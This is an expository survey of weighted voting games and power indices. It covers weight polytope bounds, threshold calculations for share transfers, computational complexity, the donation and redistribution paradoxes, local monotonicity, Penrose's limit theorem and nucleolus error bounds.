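A company's quota is usually fixed, but *Bounds for the diameter of the weight polytope* (Kurz, 2018) studies how different two sets of weights for the same game can be when each may have its own quota. The weight polytope of a game is the set of all vote shares under which every winning coalition has at least as much weight as every losing one. Inside the polytope, every winning coalition has strictly more weight than every losing one, so some quota separates them. On the boundary, a winning coalition may tie with a losing one, and then no quota works.

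To compare two sets of shares, Kurz adds up the differences for all the voters:

|w₁ − w′₁| + ... + |wₙ − w′ₙ|

The diameter of the polytope is the largest value of this sum for any two points in it. A transfer counts twice, once for the seller and once for the buyer, so a diameter of 1 means half the votes can change hands.

In [2; 1, 1, 1], any two voters win and a single voter loses, so weights in the polytope must satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₃, w₁ + w₃ ≥ w₂ and w₂ + w₃ ≥ w₁. Since the shares add up to one, this means that no voter has more than half. These weights form the middle triangle from before, with corners (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The first two corners differ by 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to a distance of 1, and no two points in the triangle are further apart.

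At the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0), the first voter has as much weight as the second and third together, so no quota lets the pair win and makes the first voter alone lose. Weights inside the polytope can come arbitrarily close to its corners and still represent the same game. For example, (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) and (0.499, 0.002, 0.499) are both inside, so the second voter can pass almost half of all the votes to the third without changing anyone's power.

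Letting the quota adjust can make a region much larger. For any shares above zero, a high enough quota requires all three voters to agree, so the region where all three must agree is the whole triangle, with a diameter of 2, the largest possible. At a fixed quota of 75 per cent, all three must agree only if each has more than 25 per cent, and the region's diameter is 1/2.

Kurz proves a general limit on the diameter. Let Δ be the largest voter's share in one set of weights for the game, and let q be the quota as a share of all votes. If q is less than 1, any other set of weights for the same game differs from this one by at most:

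4Δ / min(q, 1 − q)

The largest share, Δ, limits how far the weights can move without changing which coalitions win. Suppose a second set of weights has the same winning coalitions and a quota at least as high. Rank the voters by how much their shares shrink in proportion, starting with those that shrink most, and add them to a coalition until it reaches q under the original weights. The last voter adds at most Δ, so the coalition's original total is less than q + Δ. The coalition wins, so its total under the new weights is still at least q. Its members therefore lost less than Δ in total, even though their shares shrank most in proportion. Extending this to all the voters limits total losses to Δ / min(q, 1 − q). Gains equal losses, so the limit on the total change is twice that. If the second quota is lower, a similar argument with a losing coalition gives a limit up to twice as large.

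With 100 equal voters and a quota of 51, the limit is 0.04/0.49, or about 0.08, so two sets of weights for this game can differ in at most about 4 per cent of the votes. For quotas above Δ, Kurz gives a tighter limit of 2Δ / min(q − Δ, 1 − q), which halves this to about 2 per cent. Regions are therefore narrow when every voter is small and the quota is well away from 0 and 1. Neither condition is enough by itself. For example, if all 100 equal voters must agree, nearly all the votes can move between voters, provided the quota rises too.

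With a few large shareholders, the limit is often too large to be useful. For three equal voters and a quota of one half it is 8/3, but no two sets of shares can differ by more than 2. Even a useful limit can be well above the true diameter. For Kurz's example of 15 voters with weights of 15, 14 and so on down to 1, and a quota of 60 per cent, the first limit is 5/4 and the sharper one is 5/8, but the true diameter is much smaller than either. Kurz also shows that no limit based only on Δ and q could be tighter in every case by more than a constant factor. For any Δ and any q below 1, if there are enough voters, some game has two sets of weights that differ by at least 1/200 of his limit or of 2, whichever is smaller.

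Because each region contains a range of weights, small whole numbers are enough to describe games with few voters. In his 2011 count, Kurz found that every four-voter game can be represented with at most 8 votes in total, and every nine-voter game with at most 568. The winning coalitions of any company with nine shareholders and a billion shares can therefore be reproduced with at most 568 votes.

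### Finding the nearest threshold

Even in a wide region, a small transfer can cause a change if the company is close to the edge. The company with stakes of 35, 34, 17 and 14 per cent was only one point from a change. Among the coalitions whose totals a planned transfer would affect, those closest to the quota determine the threshold.

Boratyn and colleagues calculate the average shares of six voters, from largest to smallest, when every division of the votes is equally likely. Out of 360, the shares are 147, 87, 57, 37, 22 and 10. Suppose these are the holdings of shareholders A to F in a company with a quota of 181. A can win with any one of B, C and D, and those three can win together without A, so E and F are dummies.

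If F buys shares from A, a losing coalition with F but not A starts to win when the transfer is at least as large as the coalition's slack. A winning coalition with A but not F stops winning when the transfer is larger than the coalition's slack. The first step in finding the smallest slack is to list every total that the other four shareholders can reach.

Dynamic programming builds this list one voter at a time. Start with a total of 0. For each shareholder, copy the list, add that shareholder's weight to every number in the copy, and merge the two lists, removing duplicates. After E the list is 0 and 22, and after D it is 0, 22, 37 and 59. Adding C and B gives 16 totals:

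0, 22, 37, 57, 59, 79, 87, 94, 109, 116, 124, 144, 146, 166, 181, 203

The quota is 181 shares. F has 10, so it needs partners with at least 171. The largest total below that is 166, held by B, C and E. Together with F they have 176, five short of the quota. A has 147 shares and needs at least 34 more. The smallest total that meets this need is D's 37, which gives A and D 184, three above the quota. Three shares can therefore move from A to F without changing which coalitions win. Moving a fourth makes A and D lose, and moving a fifth makes B, C, E and F win.

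Repeating the search with other sellers shows how much the distance depends on who is selling.

| Seller to F | First coalition to change | Shares sold when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A with D, at 184 | 4 |
| B, C or D | B, C and D, at 181 | 1 |
| E | none | F can buy all 22 |

F gains nothing by buying out E, because their combined 32 shares would still not give A a majority. Buying a single share from B, C or D would make F pivotal.

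The same list contains every later threshold. If A sold all its 147 shares to F one at a time, 24 sales would change which coalitions win and the other 123 would have no effect. After the fifth sale, A's absolute Banzhaf index has fallen from 3/4 to 11/16 and D's from 1/4 to 3/16. B and C have risen from 1/4 to 5/16, and E and F from 0 to 1/16, so E is no longer a dummy even though it has not bought any shares.

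This method also works for much larger companies. Thirty shareholders can form more than a billion coalitions, but if they hold 360 whole shares between them, their coalitions can have at most 361 different totals. To calculate power as well as the distance to a threshold, one also records how many coalitions have each total.

Uncertain weights make the problem harder. If we know only a range for each voter's weight, integer linear programming can find the range of each voter's power, but Kurz noted in *Approximating Power by Weights* that this was not feasible for more than about 20 voters.

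### Why there is no fast method for every game

The list of totals is short only when the number of votes is moderate. Weights with a hundred digits are easy to write down, but they allow far more totals than a computer could store.

Even finding out whether a voter is a dummy can then be hard. One coalition in which a voter is pivotal proves that it is not a dummy, but finding that coalition may require a long search. For a voter with one vote, this search is the subset sum problem from the previous section. Deciding whether a voter has any power is therefore NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

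Calculating a voter's power index requires counting the coalitions in which the voter is pivotal, not just finding one. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik*, review earlier proofs that calculating either the Shapley–Shubik or the absolute Banzhaf index is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Comparing a voter's power in two games is complete for PP, a class that includes deciding whether most true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables make the formula true.

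Kaczmarek and Rothe study how someone could influence a voter's power by adding others to the game. They prove that, given a list of possible new voters and a limit on how many can join, deciding whether some choice of them increases a particular voter's power is complete for NP^PP. In this class, one searches for a good choice and must solve a PP problem to check each one. The result holds for both indices, and also when the aim is to decrease the voter's power, keep it the same, or prevent it from rising or falling.

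Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, extend this to removing voters. They prove it only for the absolute Banzhaf index, and only when the aim is to decrease a voter's power, keep it the same or prevent it from rising. They argue that software that often handles NP-complete problems in practice cannot handle problems this hard.

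These are worst-case results. The proofs translate logical formulas into voting games whose weights gain digits as the formulas get longer. In a small game, one can try every removal. Kaczmarek and Rothe give the example [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], in which a voter with 2 votes has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4. If the quota stays at 8, the index falls to 3/16 when a voter with 3 votes leaves, but stays at 1/4 when one of the other voters with 2 votes leaves instead.

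## Can a voter gain power by losing votes?

In every sale of shares so far, the seller's power fell or stayed the same. Whether a voter can gain power by losing votes depends on how many weights change and on which index measures power. A change can affect only one voter's weight, as when a company issues new shares to a single holder. One voter can also give votes to another, or a reform can redistribute votes among many voters. The quota stays fixed except where noted.

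### Gains, losses and gifts

If voter i gains weight and nobody else's weight changes, its pivotal window extends further down, while the other voters' coalitions keep their totals. Voter i can become pivotal to more coalitions but cannot stop being pivotal to any, so its absolute Banzhaf index cannot fall. By the same reasoning, a voter cannot gain power if its own loss of weight is the only change.

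Now suppose that one voter gives weight to another, and take any coalition S that does not contain the donor.

- If the recipient is in S, the gift makes S heavier, so S may start to win without the donor. The total of S with the donor does not change.
- If the recipient is not in S, the total of S does not change. S with the donor becomes lighter and may stop winning.

In both cases the donor can stop being pivotal to S but cannot become pivotal to it, so its absolute Banzhaf index cannot rise. If the recipient returned the votes, it would be the donor, and its index could not rise. Since this would restore the original game, the recipient's index cannot fall when it receives the votes.

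The Shapley–Shubik index follows the same rule, since losing a coalition can only lower it.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, prove more generally that a voter cannot become more likely to be pivotal, or to get the outcome it votes for, by giving votes to one other voter. This holds however likely each coalition is, assuming the gift does not change how anyone votes.

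### The donation paradox

The normalised Banzhaf index breaks this rule. Felsenthal and Machover introduced the problem in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* (1995) and called it the donation paradox. In the game [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], suppose A, who has five votes, gives one to B, who has three.

| Voter | Coalitions to which the voter is pivotal | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
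|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, then 8 | 9/19, then 1/2 | 0.55, then 0.50 |
| B | 7, then 8 | 7/19, then 1/2 | 0.30, then 0.50 |
| C, D and E, each | 1, then 0 | 1/19, then 0 | 0.05, then 0 |
| All voters | 19, then 16 | 1 | 1 |

The only coalition whose result changes is A, C, D and E, which had exactly the eight votes it needed and now has seven. Its four members are no longer pivotal in it, and B is now pivotal when it joins them. A's absolute index falls from 9/16 to 8/16, but C, D and E lose all their power. A loses one ninth of its pivotal positions, while the total for all voters falls by three nineteenths, which is a larger fraction, so A's share of the total rises.

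A recipient can lose in the same way. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest voter is pivotal to 33 of 64 coalitions. If one of the small voters gives it their only vote, this rises to 34. But the count for each of the other four small voters rises from one to two, and the total for all voters rises from 69 to 72. The largest voter's normalised index therefore falls from 0.478 to 0.472.

Felsenthal and Machover concluded that the normalised Banzhaf index was at best "seriously flawed". It misleads here as a measure of influence, because A can change the outcome less often after the gift than before. Someone who treats the index as a share of a fixed prize could accept that A's share rises, but would need to explain why the winners should divide the prize in proportion to these counts. The rule that a gift should not benefit the donor remains a standard test for measures of voting power.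 *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) lists it among the reasonable requirements that a newer measure, the Recursive Measure, satisfies.

### When many weights change

Redistributing votes among several voters can raise the power of one who loses votes, on all three indices. Suppose three shareholders have 48, 51 and 1 of a company's 100 shares, and the quota is 51. The second is a dictator, so the first has no power. If the holdings change to 47, 49 and 4, any two shareholders can win together. The first has one share fewer, but its normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices have risen from 0 to 1/3, and its absolute Banzhaf index from 0 to 1/2.

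We can see where this power comes from by splitting the change into two gifts. The first shareholder gives one share to the third, which leaves holdings of 47, 51 and 2, so the second shareholder is still a dictator. The second shareholder then gives two shares to the third and loses its majority. The first shareholder gains all its power from this second gift, even though it takes no part in it.

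Felsenthal and Machover do not consider such cases paradoxical, because a voter's own loss of votes can't help it, but transfers among the other voters can help it more than the loss hurts. Luxembourg's gain in power in 1973 is similar if one treats the three new EEC members as having previously had zero votes, since the quota stayed at about 71 per cent of the total.

Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, asked whether any division of votes rules this out. In their model, every voter has some weight, and a coalition must have more than a fraction d of the votes to win, where d is at least one half. They prove that from any starting division, some other division gives at least one voter less weight and more power, provided that there are at least:

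- six voters, for the normalised Banzhaf index at any d;
- seven voters, for the Shapley–Shubik index at any d;
- four voters, for either index under simple majority;
- four voters, for either index at any d, if the smallest voter starts with more than 2d − 1 of the votes. When d is 51 per cent, this means more than 2 per cent.

The proof uses a game in which a tiny voter has a large share of the power. Suppose there are eight voters and the quota d is 70 per cent. One voter has 1 per cent of the votes, two others have 69.25 and 29.25 per cent, and the remaining five have 0.1 per cent each. To win, the largest voter needs either the second largest or the voter with 1 per cent, and the other five are dummies. The voter with 1 per cent has a normalised Banzhaf index of 1/5 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6. A similar game exists however small that voter's weight is. The weakest of n voters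 can have at most 1/n of the power, so it can always lose weight and gain power if there are at least six voters under the Banzhaf index, or seven under the Shapley–Shubik index.

Under simple majority, the construction divides nearly all the votes equally between two voters. A third, tiny voter then has 1/3 of the power, more than the weakest of four voters can start with. This case does not depend on normalising the index, because the tiny voter's absolute Banzhaf index is 1/2, while the weakest of four or more voters can have at most 3/8.

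For some divisions of the votes among three voters, no redistribution can give any voter both more power and less weight. One example is a division of 55, 23 and 22 per cent with a quota, d, of 70 per cent.

The theorem does not specify how large the redistribution must be, and the proof uses extreme ones. Fischer and Schotter therefore simulated pairs of random divisions, treating every division of the votes as equally likely. With six voters and simple majority, at least one voter lost weight and gained power in about 30 per cent of the pairs. This percentage increased with the number of voters, at least for the small numbers they tried.

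For three voters under simple majority, the probability that some voter loses weight but gains power between two random divisions of the votes is exactly 1/16. One voter is a dictator in three quarters of the triangle of vote shares, and all three have equal power in the middle quarter. A voter can lose weight and gain power only by starting as a dummy under a dictator and ending in the middle region. A random pair of divisions goes from dictatorship to the middle with probability 3/16, and in a third of these cases one of the former dummies has lost weight. Because the two divisions are unrelated, these figures do not show how often a modest reform would have this effect.

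The two indices sometimes give different results. In one of Fischer and Schotter's examples, d is 60 per cent and four voters' shares change from 37.8, 20.2, 25.4 and 16.6 per cent to 27.9, 18.7, 7.1 and 46.4. The second voter's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 1/6 to 1/5, but its Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/6. Its absolute Banzhaf index also stays at 1/4, so the apparent gain comes only from normalising.

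A voter can also gain votes and lose power, as happens when any of these redistributions is reversed. But from some starting points, a voter who gains votes cannot lose power, however many voters there are. If all n voters have a veto, each has 1/n of the power. A voter who gains votes keeps its veto, and a veto holder always has at least as much power as anyone else, so its share cannot fall below 1/n.

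### The IMF in 1978

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend largely on its financial contribution. Dreyer and Schotter (1980), in *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund*, studied changes in countries' contributions and an amendment to the Fund's rules that took effect in April 1978. They found that 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power on the Banzhaf index. They argued that in many cases the reform may have done the opposite of what its framers intended.

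But the reform also raised the required majority from 80 to 85 per cent. Fischer and Schotter reply that a voter can lose weight and gain power without any change in the quota. Their examples confirm this, but they do not show how many of the 38 countries would have gained if the majority had stayed at 80 per cent. The calculation also used the normalised index, on which a country's share of power can rise even if it is pivotal less often.

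### Can a larger voter have less power than a smaller one?

Local monotonicity compares two voters in the same game, whereas the comparisons so far have been between one voter's power before and after a change. An index is locally monotonic if no voter ever has less power than a voter with less weight.

Both Banzhaf indices and the Shapley–Shubik index have this property. Suppose i has at least as much weight as j. If j can make a losing coalition win by joining it, and i is not a member, then i can do the same. If i is a member, replacing i with j gives a coalition that is no heavier, so it still loses, and it wins when i joins. Each coalition to which j is pivotal therefore has a counterpart of the same size to which i is pivotal.

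The Public Good index, which Manfred Holler proposed, lacks this property. It counts only minimal winning coalitions, those in which every member is necessary, and gives each voter a share in proportion to the number it belongs to. Holler and Napel (2004), in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, give the example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The minimal winning coalitions are:

- the voter with 35 votes and the voter with 20;
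- the voter with 35 and any two of those with 15;
- the voter with 20 and all three of those with 15.

The voter with 20 votes belongs to two of these five coalitions and each voter with 15 belongs to three, so their Public Good indices are 2/15 and 3/15. The voter with 20 votes ranks lower because it can win with the largest voter alone, without a third member.

On this index, a voter can gain power by giving up votes. If the voter with 20 votes gives up five and nobody receives them, the largest voter needs two partners instead of one. The voter who gave up the votes then belongs to four minimal winning coalitions, and its index rises from 2/15 to 2/11, although its absolute Banzhaf index falls from 5/16 to 1/4.

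Felsenthal and Machover consider it pathological for an index to rank a larger voter below a smaller one, and would reject any index that can do so. Holler and Napel reply that power may really fall as weight rises, and that an index should be able to show this. They also ask why not simply use the weights if larger voters must always rank higher. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are a partial answer, since they never rank a larger voter below a smaller one but can give voters with very different weights the same power.

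There are better examples of larger voters with less power. Laruelle and Valenciano imagine a parliament with one large right-wing party and three small left-wing parties. The large party can win with any one of the small parties, and the three small parties can win together. Because the small parties always vote alike and against the large one, each of them is pivotal in every vote and the large party never is. Holler and Napel note that a party in the political centre may be pivotal more often than a somewhat larger party at the edge. Alonso-Meijide, Bowles and colleagues (2009) find in *Monotonicity of power in games with a priori unions* that local monotonicity often fails "for good reasons" when some voters have formed alliances in advance.

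In these cases the reversal comes from information about how the voters behave. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that no such reversal can occur when the probability of a coalition depends only on its size, as it does for the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. The Public Good index reverses the ranking without any such information, so a defence of it has to justify which coalitions it counts. Holler and Napel argue that a successful coalition produces a public good, which all its members enjoy in full. They attribute the presence of unneeded members in a coalition to luck or shared preferences, not power. The index may be a reasonable way to study who benefits from a decision, but it leaves out many cases in which a voter could change the result.

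### The cost of local monotonicity

The Public Good index needs no correction when all minimal winning coalitions have the same number of members. Freixas and Kurz prove in *The cost of getting local monotonicity* that the index then never ranks a voter with more votes below one with fewer. The result does not cover the example above, where these coalitions have two, three or four members.

For other games, Freixas and Kurz combine the index with the Banzhaf index. Each voter's score is:

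α × (number of coalitions to which the voter is pivotal) + (1 − α) × (number of minimal winning coalitions that include the voter)

In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the voter with 20 votes has counts of 5 and 2, and a voter with 15 has 3 and 3. The larger voter scores at least as high when 5α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 3α + 3(1 − α), or α ≥ 1/3.

The cost of local monotonicity is the smallest α that guarantees local monotonicity in every game with a given number of voters. Freixas and Kurz show that for seven voters this cost is at least 2/3, using the game [2; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], whose quota is below half the votes. The largest voter is pivotal to seven coalitions but belongs to only one minimal winning coalition, because it can win alone. Each small voter is pivotal to five coalitions and belongs to five minimal winning coalitions. The largest voter therefore scores at least as high as the others only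 if 7α + (1 − α) ≥ 5, which means α ≥ 2/3.

With n voters, the same kind of game requires α to be at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 0.9 for 21 voters and approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, which leaves almost no weight for the Public Good index.

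## When is vote share a good measure of power?

Vote share is often close to power in large voting bodies, unlike in most of the examples so far, which had only a few voters. *Power Measures in Large Weighted Voting Games* (Lindner, 2004) compares the two for the Council of the European Union under the Treaty of Nice, which set voting weights for 27 member states. Each country's normalised Banzhaf index is within 10 per cent of its vote share, and its Shapley–Shubik index is within 5 per cent. Felsenthal and Machover proposed a rule with a quota nearer half the votes, under which the Banzhaf indices are within 1 per cent of vote share.

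### From counting coalitions to a bell curve

The absolute Banzhaf index of voter i is the probability that the other voters' total falls in i's pivotal window when each of them tosses a fair coin. Voter k then adds wₖ to the total half the time and nothing otherwise, which contributes wₖ/2 to the average total and wₖ²/4 to its variance. The standard deviation of the total is therefore:

σ = ½ √(sum of wₖ² over the other voters)

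With many voters, the total usually has an approximately normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of landing in a narrow window is then close to the window's width times the height of the curve at that point:

absolute Banzhaf index of i ≈ wᵢ × (height of the curve at the quota)

If the height is nearly the same for every voter, power is proportional to weight.

When the quota is half the total weight, the average of the others' total is exactly in the middle of i's window. The window is then at the top of the curve, where the height is 1/(σ√(2π)). If no voter contributes much to σ, we can use the same σ for everyone, which gives:

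absolute Banzhaf index of i ≈ wᵢ √(2 / (π × sum of all squared weights))

Penrose published this formula in 1952. According to Lindner, he outlined an argument for it but did not give a rigorous proof.

Vote share can approximate power well even with 20 voters. Suppose ten shareholders have two shares each, ten have one share each, and a resolution needs 16 of the 30 votes.

| Shares held | Pivotal window | Absolute Banzhaf, exact | Absolute Banzhaf, Penrose's formula |
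|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 to 15 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.111 | 0.113 |

The holders of two shares have 66.7 per cent of the votes and 67.1 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

Vote share approximates only relative power. With 100 equal voters, each has an absolute Banzhaf index (the chance of being pivotal) of about 0.08, and with 10,000 equal voters it is about 0.008. Each voter's vote share falls by a factor of 100, but the index falls only by a factor of 10.

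### When the bell curve misleads

A voter with a small share of the votes can still be too large for the approximation if its weight is large compared with σ, the typical variation in the others' total. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives an example with one holder of 3,200 votes, 64,000 holders of one vote each and a quota of 33,600, half the total. The large holder has only 1/21 of the votes, or 4.8 per cent.

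If each small holder decides how to vote by tossing a coin, together they cast 32,000 yes votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 126. The large holder is pivotal whenever they cast between 30,400 and 33,599 yes votes. This range extends more than 12 standard deviations on each side of the average, so the large holder is almost certain to be pivotal. Its absolute and normalised Banzhaf indices are both almost exactly 1, or 21 times its vote share.

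Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, proves that this problem does not disappear in larger companies. He gives one holder 2n² votes and 2n³ others one vote each, again with a quota of one half. As n grows, the large holder's vote share shrinks to zero while its normalised Banzhaf index approaches 1. This happens because the large holder's weight grows like n², while the standard deviation of the number of small holders voting yes grows only like n^1.5.

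The approximation can also fail when the possible totals form clusters with gaps between them. In another of Kurz's examples, with n set to 11, 23 holders have 242 votes each and 2,662 have one vote each. The quota is half the total, or 4,114 votes. When 11 large holders vote yes, they supply 2,662 votes and the small holders add about 1,331, so the proposal falls about 121 short. When 12 vote yes, it has about 121 more than it needs. The small holders' total has a standard deviation of only 26, so they almost never change the result. They have 32 per cent of the votes but less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

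A large holder's window is 242 votes wide, the same as the distance between clusters, so it always contains about one cluster. A small holder's window is one vote wide and falls in a gap between clusters. As n grows in this family of companies, every holder's vote share tends to zero. The small holders' combined power also tends to zero, even though together they keep about a third of the votes.

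Luxembourg's position in 1958 was an extreme case of the same problem, since the other countries could reach only even totals. More voters would not necessarily have helped. Lindner describes games with one lighter voter and n equal, heavier ones. If the lighter voter has one vote, the others have two each and winning takes more than half the votes, the lighter voter is a dummy when n is odd and has exactly as much power as each of the others when n is even, so its power never settles at half of theirs as n grows.

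### Penrose's limit theorem

Penrose's formula implies that the ratio between two voters' powers should approach the ratio between their weights as voters keep joining a body, provided that existing voters keep their weights and the quota stays at half the total. Researchers call this Penrose's limit theorem, although Lindner's example shows that it is not always true.

Lindner and Machover, in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, proved it for the Banzhaf index at a quota of one half under two conditions:

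- The weights are positive whole numbers, and only finitely many different weights occur.
- The weights that occur infinitely often have no common divisor greater than 1.

If the weights come from a finite list, no holder's weight can keep growing, as it does in the companies with 2n² votes. The condition on divisors rules out Lindner's example, where 2 is the only weight that occurs infinitely often. If the recurring weights are 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, coalitions near the middle can reach both odd and even totals, and neighbouring totals become almost equally common.

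This last step uses a local central limit theorem, which gives the probability of each total separately. The proof needs this because a pivotal window may contain only one total, and an ordinary central limit theorem gives probabilities only for ranges of totals that are wide compared with one vote.

For the Shapley–Shubik index there is a stronger result, which Neyman (1982) proved in *Renewal Theory For Sampling Without Replacement*. Let Δ again be the largest voter's share of the votes, and q the quota as a share. Define the total error as the sum, over all voters, of the difference between power and vote share. For any ε above zero, there are constants δ and K such that the total error is below ε whenever:

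Δ < δ and KΔ < q < 1 − KΔ

The Shapley–Shubik index approaches vote share when every voter has a small share of the votes and the quota is not too close to zero or to all the votes. The weights need not be whole numbers or come from a finite list, and the quota need not be one half. But Neyman's proof does not give usable values for δ and K, so we cannot use the theorem to calculate how large the error is in a particular company.

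Vote share also approximates the Shapley–Shubik index at other quotas, because the index averages over all values of p in the model where every voter supports a proposal with the same probability p. For a given p, the expected share of yes votes is about p, and when all voters are small the actual share is close to it. The yes share is therefore likely to fall near the quota q only when p is close to q. As p rises past q, the whole bell curve of possible yes shares moves across the quota. Adding up the curve's heights at the quota over these values of p gives the area under the curve, which is 1. Voter i's index is about wᵢ times this area, which equals its vote share. The approximation can fail if the quota is too close to 0 or 1, because part of the curve then never crosses it.

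In Gafni and colleagues' company, for example, if the voters join in random order, the large holder is equally likely to be in any of 64,001 positions. It is pivotal in 3,200 of them, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 5.0 per cent, close to its 4.8 per cent of the votes. In the clustered companies, power also follows vote share in the limit, because varying p moves the clusters past the quota.

A small total error does not guarantee that vote share is accurate for each voter. In Lindner's example with a single one-vote holder, the total error shrinks to zero as the number of other voters grows, but the one-vote holder is always either a dummy or as powerful as someone with two votes. Lindner and Machover therefore derive a result about ratios only for weights whose holders together keep at least some fixed fraction of the votes as the body grows. For any two voters with such weights, the ratio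 between their Shapley–Shubik indices approaches the ratio between their weights at every fixed quota strictly between 0 and 1.

### The Banzhaf index at other quotas

Lindner and Machover suspected that similar results held for the Banzhaf index at other quotas. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) states this as a conjecture for voters whose weights remain important. Lindner explains that a proof was difficult because both the approximate probability and its error tend to zero at these quotas, so a small error may still be large compared with the probability. A quota of one half stays near the average total as the number of voters grows, but the distance between any other quota and the average grows faster than σ, which moves the quota further into the tail of the bell curve.

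Kurz gives a simple counterexample to the conjecture, in which n voters have two votes each and n have one vote each. At a quota of one half, this satisfies the conditions of Lindner and Machover's theorem, so as n grows, the power of a two-vote holder approaches twice that of a one-vote holder. At any other fixed quota, he finds numerically that the total error of the normalised Banzhaf index approaches a positive number instead of zero.

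The limit can be worked out by looking at coalitions near the quota. For quotas above one half, coalitions become rarer as their totals increase. Let z be the factor by which their number grows when the total falls by one vote, so z is 1 at a quota of one half and larger at higher quotas. Two effects determine the ratio of power between a two-vote holder and a one-vote holder:

- The two-vote holder's window extends one vote lower, where coalitions are z times as common. This multiplies its power by 1 + z, which is more than 2.
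- A voter can be pivotal only to coalitions that do not already include it, and most coalitions near a high quota include most of the larger voters. A fraction 1/(1 + z²) of them leave out a given two-vote holder, compared with 1/(1 + z) for a one-vote holder.

Multiplying these effects gives a power ratio of (1 + z)²/(1 + z²). It equals 2 when z is 1 and falls towards 1 as z grows. To find z, note that one holder of each kind must contribute 3q votes between them on average:

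2z²/(1 + z²) + z/(1 + z) = 3q

The two-vote holders always have two thirds of the votes. In very large companies of this kind, their power is:

| Quota | Power of a two-vote holder relative to a one-vote holder | Two-vote holders' share of power | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 66.7% | 0 |
| 60% | 1.97 | 66.3% | 0.007 |
| 66⅔% | 1.92 | 65.7% | 0.019 |
| 75% | 1.81 | 64.4% | 0.045 |
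| 90% | 1.45 | 59.2% | 0.149 |
| Approaching 100% | 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.333 |

The conjecture fails at every quota except one half, but at 60 per cent or two thirds the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. This fits the figures for the Treaty of Nice, where the Banzhaf indices were close to vote share even though the quota was above half. However, the example has a narrow range of weights. The error can be much larger when some voters have hundreds of times as many votes as others, as in the clustered companies.

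Such failures may be rare among real voting bodies. *L S Penrose's limit theorem: tests by simulation* (Chang, Chua and Machover, 2006) tests whether the limit theorem holds with probability 1 for large classes of games. Its simulations support this for the Banzhaf index at a quota of 50 per cent.

For that quota, Kurz conjectures that the total error is at most a constant times Δ times the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. He checked games with two different weights and up to 1,000 voters. In many cases, the constant needed was highest at 999 or 1,000 voters, so the calculations do not show that the constant stops growing.

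### The nucleolus and its error bound

Limit theorems describe what happens as each voter's share of the votes becomes ever smaller. Deciding whether vote share is a good enough measure of power in a particular company requires a bound on the error that depends on that company's own weights and quota. The clearest such bound is for the nucleolus, which treats power as a share of a prize.

Suppose the winning coalition receives a prize worth 1, and consider a proposed division of the prize among all the voters. A coalition's excess is what it could win by itself (1 or 0) minus what its members would receive. A high excess means the coalition has a strong reason to object. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Kurz and colleagues point out that the nucleolus also appears as equilibrium prices in models of competing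 lobbyists, and as a prediction of some models of bargaining under majority rule.

In an example from Kurz, four shareholders hold 42, 40, 9 and 9 per cent of a company and decide by simple majority. The largest can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together. If a total of 1 is divided so that the largest receives a and the others share the rest equally, the largest and one partner together receive (1 + 2a)/3, and the other three together receive 1 − a. The nucleolus makes the smaller of these amounts as large as possible. This happens when they are equal, at a = 2/5, so the nucleolus is 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are both 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

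Kurz and his co-authors prove that the total error between the nucleolus and vote share is at most:

2Δ / min(q, 1 − q)

If each voter received its vote share, every winning coalition would receive at least q. The smallest amount that any winning coalition receives is at least as large under the nucleolus, so every winning coalition still receives at least q. The rest of the proof follows the earlier one about how far weights can move within a region, with each voter's part of the prize replacing its new weight.

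If the largest share is 1 per cent and the quota is one half, the total error is at most 0.04, so at most 2 per cent of the prize goes to different voters than it would under vote share. A quota of 75 per cent doubles that limit to 4 per cent of the prize. For the company with a 42 per cent shareholder, the limit on the total error is about 1.7, which is of little use because the total error can never exceed 2.

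The nucleolus can even equal vote share exactly. For whole-number weights, Kurz and colleagues show that this happens whenever:

min(q, 1 − q) × m > 2tw²

Here m is the number of voters with the rarest weight, t is the number of different weights and w is the largest weight. A body with 300 voters at each of the weights 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 1,500 meets this condition, since the left side is about 133 and the right side is 96.

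In smaller bodies, the nucleolus can change sharply when one more small voter joins. Suppose five voters have four votes each, the others have one vote each, and the quota is 58 per cent. With six or eight one-vote members, the nucleolus equals vote share. With seven, it gives each large voter 1/5 and the small voters nothing.

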